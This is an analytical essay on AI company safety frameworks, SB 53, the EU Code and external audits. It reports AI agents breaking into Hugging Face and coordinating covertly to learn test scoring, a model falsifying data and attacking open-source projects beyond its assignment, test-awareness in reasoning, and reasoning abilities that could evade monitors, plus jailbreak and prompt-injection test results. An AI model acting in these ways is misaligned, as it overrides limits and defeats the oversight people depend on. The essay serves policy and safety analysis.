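Critics accuse companies of opacity, which means showing too little for others to check their decisions, and of laxity, which means setting standards too low. The two accusations are easy to confuse, but a company can be guilty of only one.

The missing threshold for Astra's debugging test is evidence of opacity, because the threshold could be strict or generous. The private Safeguards Report, Google's late model card and Meta's undisclosed thresholds are also evidence of opacity. So are many of the zero scores from Stelling and colleagues, because a company may have an internal auditor that its framework doesn't mention. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

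The best evidence of laxity comes from the companies' own published policies. OpenAI lets its leaders overrule their safety advisers and allows weaker safeguards if a competitor is careless. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases. This overstates it, because Anthropic must still publish its analysis and, in one situation, delay. But the criticism is about the policy's content, so Anthropic could not answer it by publishing more.

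Anthropic received the highest grade for sharing information, a B+, five months after it dropped that promise. The grade also reflects a company's positions on regulation and whether it answered the institute's survey, so it doesn't measure openness alone. Still, Anthropic publicly explained what it was giving up and why. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model missed a strict standard that no outsider could have graded.

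OpenAI could answer the complaint about the debugging test by publishing one number, but publishing more would not remove leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Releasing the group's full advice on every model would only show how often leadership had overruled it.

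## What the law requires of the frameworks

Until 2025, nobody outside an AI company could make it follow its own safety framework. California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they write. The European Union requires them to assess and reduce severe risks, and its code of practice explains how.

### California's duty to follow one's own framework

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It left the voluntary frameworks largely as they were and attached penalties to them. Supporters of the bill wrote in a California State Senate press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments".

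SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no capability thresholds itself and does not require a developer to stop when a model reaches one. But the developer must comply with its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

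When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

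The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra deal at length with that kind of misuse.

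A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about these matters. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee.

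SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. This protection could matter more than the fines, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework. Lawmakers removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

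- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Three of the four require actual harm. An earlier draft would have made companies report the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt, but a change on 5 September 2025 removed that duty, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

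The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Nobody was injured. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since the agents got past OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to show both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk materially increased.

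In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, and it made this request in the last days of the legislative session.

### New York's RAISE Act

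New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, though The Next Web calls its requirements stronger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

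### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

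Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to meet the law's requirements in some other way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's safety chapter into a sample document for an imaginary company. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply and does not represent METR's recommendations.

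The company always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It adds any others it identifies for a particular model. For each risk, it defines **risk tiers** based on capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the higher ones.

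METR's sample shows how precise a tier could be. A model reaches one of its cyber tiers if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Testers can measure this far more easily than they can apply OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". But the Code does not prescribe METR's tier, and each company writes its own.

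The company then makes an **acceptance decision** by comparing its test results with the tiers, considering how well the safeguards work and adding a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The company decides what is acceptable, but must explain the decision to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

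The Code also expects companies to have their models independently evaluated, and to give the outside evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a version with minimal safeguards. A company can skip independent evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It may also proceed without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

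The first exception saves companies from repeating the whole process for a minor update. It could become a large loophole if a company judged similarity too loosely, especially since two versions of a model can have similar abilities but behave differently. Evaluators would therefore need to compare behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

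For its most capable models, the company repeats the full assessment at least every six months. It can skip this if nothing relevant has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the similar-safety exception applies. A company that releases models as quickly as OpenAI did in autumn 2026 might often qualify for the one-month exception, although each new model would need its own assessment before release.

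### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

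The argument is about two passages in the Preparedness Framework's entry for High cybersecurity. The first describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, prevent the company from managing other dangers. The second, in the next column of the same table, lists what OpenAI must do, which includes requiring "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. That requirement does not mention autonomy.

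The Midas Project read the requirement literally, as applying to any model with a High rating and large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, had already called the requirement's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

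The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, even if OpenAI honestly intended something else. OpenAI's interpretation has some support. The passage on autonomy explains why a cybersecurity rating would call for protection against misalignment at all, and the column containing the requirement is headed "safeguard guidelines". But the requirement includes a condition about internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added another about autonomy. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman also read the clause much as the Midas Project did, though he added "probably". He wrote that ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about the clause.

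Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Its experts and the Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model fell short, and the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of long, multi-stage attacks. Yet OpenAI also wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. The evidence suggests that the model was getting closer to long-range autonomy, but does not establish that it had reached that level.

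OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that it had the safeguards anyway. It was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed by early December. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. In a lawsuit, good faith might therefore not have protected OpenAI, and a court would have had to decide what the clause meant.

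The Midas Project returned to the claim after the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's earlier excuse could not apply to them. But the framework's wording was again too loose to settle the matter, and Johnston said the Critical threshold was open to dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had used covered "all severity levels".

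### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. This document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU Code calls for. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

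| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
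| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Highest level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used inside OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity | Covered in some cases, where a model could circumvent oversight |
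| Weaker safeguards if a competitor is careless | Allowed under conditions | Not mentioned |

The legal document is broader in some ways. It sets a lower bar for severe harm, and it again covers manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring a released model will often work better than testing it before release.

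The cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal document closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in its older document, with almost the same wording at the top. But the legal document doesn't attach a specific action to each level. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it "may" seek help from outside experts. The legal document also leaves out the older document's clearest instruction, which is to halt development at Critical.

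The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would probably violate that framework if it used a model with High cybersecurity ability throughout the company without safeguards against misalignment. Under SB 53, however, the Attorney General would first have to show that this also violated OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is much less specific.

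The Preparedness Framework may still have some legal weight. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. OpenAI also says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of how it decides on releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes at least those parts enforceable, though the argument would be difficult where the two documents differ.

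The separation could have an innocent explanation. The Preparedness Framework contains experiments and plans that OpenAI expects to revise, and a company might publish fewer of them if every sentence could lead to a fine. But the separation also lets OpenAI keep its most demanding promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

### Federal access without published criteria

In June 2026, the US government took a different approach that did not depend on what companies had written in their frameworks. An executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the government did not intend to require a licence.

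The government also used compulsion that month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. A company that knows the government has already taken a competitor's models off the market has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. Even without a formal refusal, it can see that releasing a model against the government's wishes could be expensive.

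Lawfare's description fits the pressure on companies better than it fits the procedure. A licensing system normally has published criteria, a formal decision and some way to appeal, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement. The comparison to licensing is also harder to apply to OpenAI's release of Astra, because the government did not impose the wait before it.

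Unlike SB 53, this federal power can remove a model from the market. But a company cannot prepare to meet a standard it has not seen, and the public cannot judge whether the government applied it fairly.

### California's lawsuit and the calls for common standards

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions.

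Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports one of the more serious allegations, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

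The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Changing its practices could cost OpenAI far more than the fines. These laws also cover conduct that the company's framework never mentions.

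California's use of general laws suggests that SB 53 was poorly suited to this incident. Under SB 53, the state would have to stretch the definition of a reportable incident, and it could win only penalties for breaking a framework. In a lawsuit about unfair practices and public danger, the state can argue directly that OpenAI's testing was unsafe.

In its reply, OpenAI offered to work with the Attorney General on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". In August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called for a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development. Such a law would protect OpenAI from losing business to less careful American competitors. It might also replace a growing number of state laws with a single set of rules, which would be convenient for any large company.

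On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law. The drawback of this order is that principles many countries can accept may be too general to show a company when to stop.

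### Do enforceable promises reward vague ones?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises not to release a dangerous model unless it takes expert attackers at least 100 hours to get past its safeguards. Tests show it takes 60 hours, and the company releases the model anyway. It has clearly violated its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A second company promises "appropriate" safeguards, which experts get past in 10 hours. Its model is much easier to misuse, but the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation.

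Johnston made a related complaint about SB 53 in February. He said the law sets a low minimum standard because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it, and can still change the plan.

OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this incentive. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to clarify the wording of one requirement in a way that would make it less demanding. Less than four months later, it published a more general document as its framework under SB 53, and that document omits the requirement. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, and a careful lawyer would hesitate to include a promise that the company might fail to keep.

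SB 53 did not necessarily make OpenAI's promises vaguer. The Preparedness Framework was already vague about which safeguards would be sufficient in April 2025, months before the law passed. Companies also have reasons to be specific, since customers, employees and outside reviewers may trust a clear promise more. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because the company must publish and explain every material change.

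The European approach reduces the problem but does not remove it, because companies can still choose generous tiers. The Code requires them to define measurable tiers rather than only promise to act appropriately, and to justify their acceptance decisions to a regulator that can question them and impose large fines.

California could go further without setting the thresholds itself. It could require each company to state what test result would count as reaching a threshold and what it would then do, and fine any company that left either out. Companies might respond by setting thresholds their models would never reach, so someone would still have to judge whether the thresholds were reasonable. But OpenAI would at least have had to publish the pass mark for Astra's debugging test, which SB 53 probably allows it to keep secret.

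## What external review can add

A published pass mark lets outsiders check one number, but someone has to examine the model, the records or the staff's reasoning to check how the company arrived at it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results from five named organisations and four unnamed security firms. Anthropic has let an outside group review its argument about risk. These reviewers are limited mostly by what the company shows them and how much time they get.

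### Five kinds of review

| What the reviewer examines | Access the reviewer needs | Error the review could catch |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | The model without its safeguards, ideally in a version that does not refuse, with plenty of time and computing power | The company underestimates what the model can do |
| The safeguards | The protected model, and information on which layer blocked each request | Attackers can get past protections that the company trusts |
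| The risk argument | The full internal report, the evidence behind it and staff who can answer questions | The test results are right, but the conclusion does not follow from them |
| Compliance with the company's own rules | Internal records, dates and decisions | The company skipped a step or read a rule in its own favour |
| An incident | Activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the staff who responded | The company misunderstands the cause and fixes the wrong thing |

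In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an outside tester could have measured how long the model could work alone, but only a compliance reviewer would have asked whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards. Compliance does not guarantee safety, though, because a company can fully follow a weak rule. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the outcome was safe.

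For Astra, OpenAI reports outside reviews only of capabilities and safeguards. These reviews include tests of the model's behavior, since OpenAI treats good alignment as a safeguard. OpenAI also showed selected outsiders its biological attack scenarios and asked for feedback. But it mentions no outside reviewer of the full Safeguards Report, which contains the case for release.

### What outsiders found Astra could do

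The security firm Irregular ran the largest outside test of Astra's hacking skills. In its FrontierCyber suite, models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 percent. Irregular breaks the results down by the difficulty it had predicted for each challenge.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
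|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very good. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. The zero on the Elite level is also weak evidence of a firm limit, because there were only seven Elite challenges. If they were a random sample of such targets, a model that could break about a third of such targets would still have a 5 percent chance of failing all seven.

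Irregular also set ten longer scenarios in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, and its average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol. In Irregular's tests of evasion, however, the two models performed almost the same, with Astra succeeding 52 percent of the time and Sol 51 percent.

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It did not say which of OpenAI's levels these findings implied. OpenAI rated the model Critical, largely because of its own trials against a browser and an operating system.

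Differences in effort may explain part of the gap between the two sets of test results. OpenAI let up to 64 copies of Astra work together for more than a day, while Irregular does not report how long it gave the model for each challenge. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. An outside tester using less computing power can easily miss an ability the company has already seen.

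Irregular's main contribution was to test a wider range of targets. Its successes against databases, phones and other software make it easier to argue that the "many" in the Critical threshold was met. Its failures against the hardest targets are also the best published evidence for a lower rating, and readers might not have learned of them from OpenAI's trials alone.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got more mixed results. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, 57.8 percent. It roughly matched Sol on a test about human pathogens, with 65.9 percent against 66.5, and did worse on another test, with 61.6 percent against 67.6.

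SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused, whereas OpenAI counted refusals as wrong in one score and right in another. Leaving them out avoids both extremes, but it could still inflate the model's score if the questions it refuses are the hardest.

Astra improved more clearly on SecureBio's practical tasks than on its questions. A version of Astra with few refusals rebuilt published biological AI models and reached 83 percent of their original performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol on the same six tasks. Astra was the first model SecureBio tested that could design usable proteins within the set limits on time and computing power.

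The two models scored almost the same, 0.728 and 0.726, on a test of evading biosecurity screening. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts were unsure it would work in practice.

These results matter because OpenAI's own tests for Critical biology mostly measure how well a model predicts experimental results, while SecureBio tested other abilities that an expert might use. But OpenAI does not say what score on SecureBio's tests would have changed its rating, so readers cannot tell how close the results came to changing it.

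### How well Astra's safeguards held

Four private red-teaming firms, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, tried to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI gave them more access than customers get, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it had to unlock behaviour forbidden by OpenAI's policies and not badly damage the model's abilities.

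OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, but they had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot see. The firms may also have tested the model after OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses. The result of "no qualifying jailbreak" is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say how many hours the firms spent.

SecureBio tested responses to both harmful and harmless requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. But it allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. The improvement in safety therefore came with some loss of usefulness, which a test of only harmful requests would not have shown.

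Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested Astra and Sol against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent. It used 1,810 attacks collected earlier in the year. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27 percent against Sol.

OpenAI's internal test looks more reassuring, with Astra resisting 99.79 percent of indirect attacks. Much of the gap comes from repetition. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3 percent of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). Gray Swan's figure is still almost three times that. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure is wrong, but a customer deciding whether to trust Astra with a mailbox would want to know both.

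### Three days with the model

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Apollo thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The testing period was short, and Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. A company planning a launch would find it harder to say this about its own good results.

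AISI had too little time as well. It measured abilities that could help Astra avoid the monitors that read its reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, which is where monitoring matters most. It did get results on simpler tasks:

- Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes.
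- When told to follow a rule about how it wrote its reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol.
- In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to users were missing.

The first two results mean that a monitor could see less of Astra's thinking, and that Astra has more control over what the monitor sees. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about monitoring overall. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately puts the time horizon for unwritten reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which supports AISI's result, though the full range is 8 minutes to an hour.

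The missing summaries were a problem for AISI, which planned to use them to monitor models during its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's staff can read the full reasoning, so they might not have noticed this defect in the company's service.

AISI's findings on behaviour were the least comfortable for OpenAI. According to the system card, Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It often tried to ask for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to.

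On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI added that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The card had not included this comparison, so customers learned of it after the launch. OpenAI had presented Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, and most of its own tests supported that. Both claims can be true, because a model may respect the limits in most situations and still do worse in one.

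A company also chooses which outside findings to publicize. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from Socket, a company that sells software security, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less flattering independent results. OpenAI published those results in the system card, so it did not hide them, but far fewer people read a system card than a launch announcement.

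### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has done the most prominent reviews of a company's argument about risk. It agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed parts of the reasoning. In its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

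In the February disagreement, METR had to ask whether Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to justify the word "very". A capability test cannot settle that question, and METR did not need to find a new ability in the model to address it.

METR could use confidential evidence for its October 2026 estimate of how fast AI was advancing at Anthropic. Readers cannot see that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. This is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, provided METR is competent and free to disagree.

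### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare the redactions significant on their own. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

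Oddly, the rule would not require a review of a model that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon unless the model could also automate AI research. The Trust can fill this gap because, since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. It must also approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. But the reviews it requests may be private, so the public might learn nothing from them.

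Anthropic sets fairly strict conditions for reviewers:

- They must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
- They must have reasons to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies does not qualify.
- The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their superiors, can have neither a financial interest nor a close personal relationship with anyone there.

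Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They assess whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any hide the reason for a disagreement. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

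The timing is a weaker point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers get it within a week of those two bodies. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. By then the company has made its decision, so a critical review could only lead it to change that decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

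Since July, Anthropic has also been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one external reviewer sees each section. This makes it easier to find the right expertise, but a risk argument can fail because of how its sections depend on each other. A biologist may accept the biology section on the assumption that security is good, while the security reviewer never learns how much that section relies on it.

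No mandatory review appears to have taken place by early December 2026. METR's October work covered one question rather than a full Risk Report. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is also a doubling, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The two baselines differ, and Anthropic also requires signs that the trend will lead to still faster progress, so METR's figure does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But if an outside estimate that close to the threshold cannot trigger a review, the company has a lot of control over when its duty to undergo review begins.

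### Finding out what went wrong

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had mainly been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have done a lot by storing the answers somewhere safer. But agents that are trying to find out how they will be graded may look in many other places, so removing one target will not stop them.

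OpenAI also wrote a technical report on the incident and used what it learned to design new tests. On problems very similar to those in the incident, Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents in 43 percent of sampled runs, compared with under 4 percent for Astra. A good incident review can therefore improve the capability and safeguard tests for the next model.

Reviewers can examine only the incidents they know about. If California is right that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its cases of lost control during testing, someone invited to study a single break-in could not have judged whether it was typical. A reviewer would need the full list of incidents, and preferably the right to choose which ones to study.

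The testers have had incidents too. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in July 2026 took place on the live internet, and some were aimed at real people. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper, which found them in 122 attempts, or about 16 percent. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* adds that a private security tester reported similar behaviour.

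AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the companies' cyber safeguards. Both were common practice because they show the most a model can do. A thorough capability review needs the same access, so more outside testing means more places where a dangerous model runs without protection, unless the testers' security improves. In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers. AISI described changes to its systems on 1 October and said that work remained.

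AISI published a useful and candid analysis of why the agents had behaved as they did, but AISI was investigating itself. A government tester would benefit from outside incident review for the same reasons a company would.

### Grading the audit

Readers of an external review currently have no simple way to tell whether the reviewers spent three days with a model or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing.

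- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, with limited access. This is roughly the best of current practice.
- **Level 2** gives auditors much more non-public information. They also examine how the company works, and rely less on its own statements.
- **Level 3** requires still deeper access and more independent checking, beyond what auditors can readily do today.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Rival governments might accept it as proof that each was keeping to a treaty.

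Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Most of the outside work on Astra looks like level 1. METR's use of confidential evidence at Anthropic comes closer to level 2, though only on a narrow question.

The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is. A company could fail a level 2 audit and still advertise that it had undergone one, so the scheme works only if the auditor's conclusions are published with the level. Even so, a published level would have helped readers of Astra's system card, which lists both a short test by Apollo and a suite of 226 challenges by Irregular under external evaluation.

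### Five objections

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of Astra's safeguards would help attackers, and details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. But a company can share a document with a reviewer without publishing it, and Anthropic's policy already allows nearly full access under a duty of confidentiality. The drawback is that the public has to trust the reviewer's account of evidence it cannot see.

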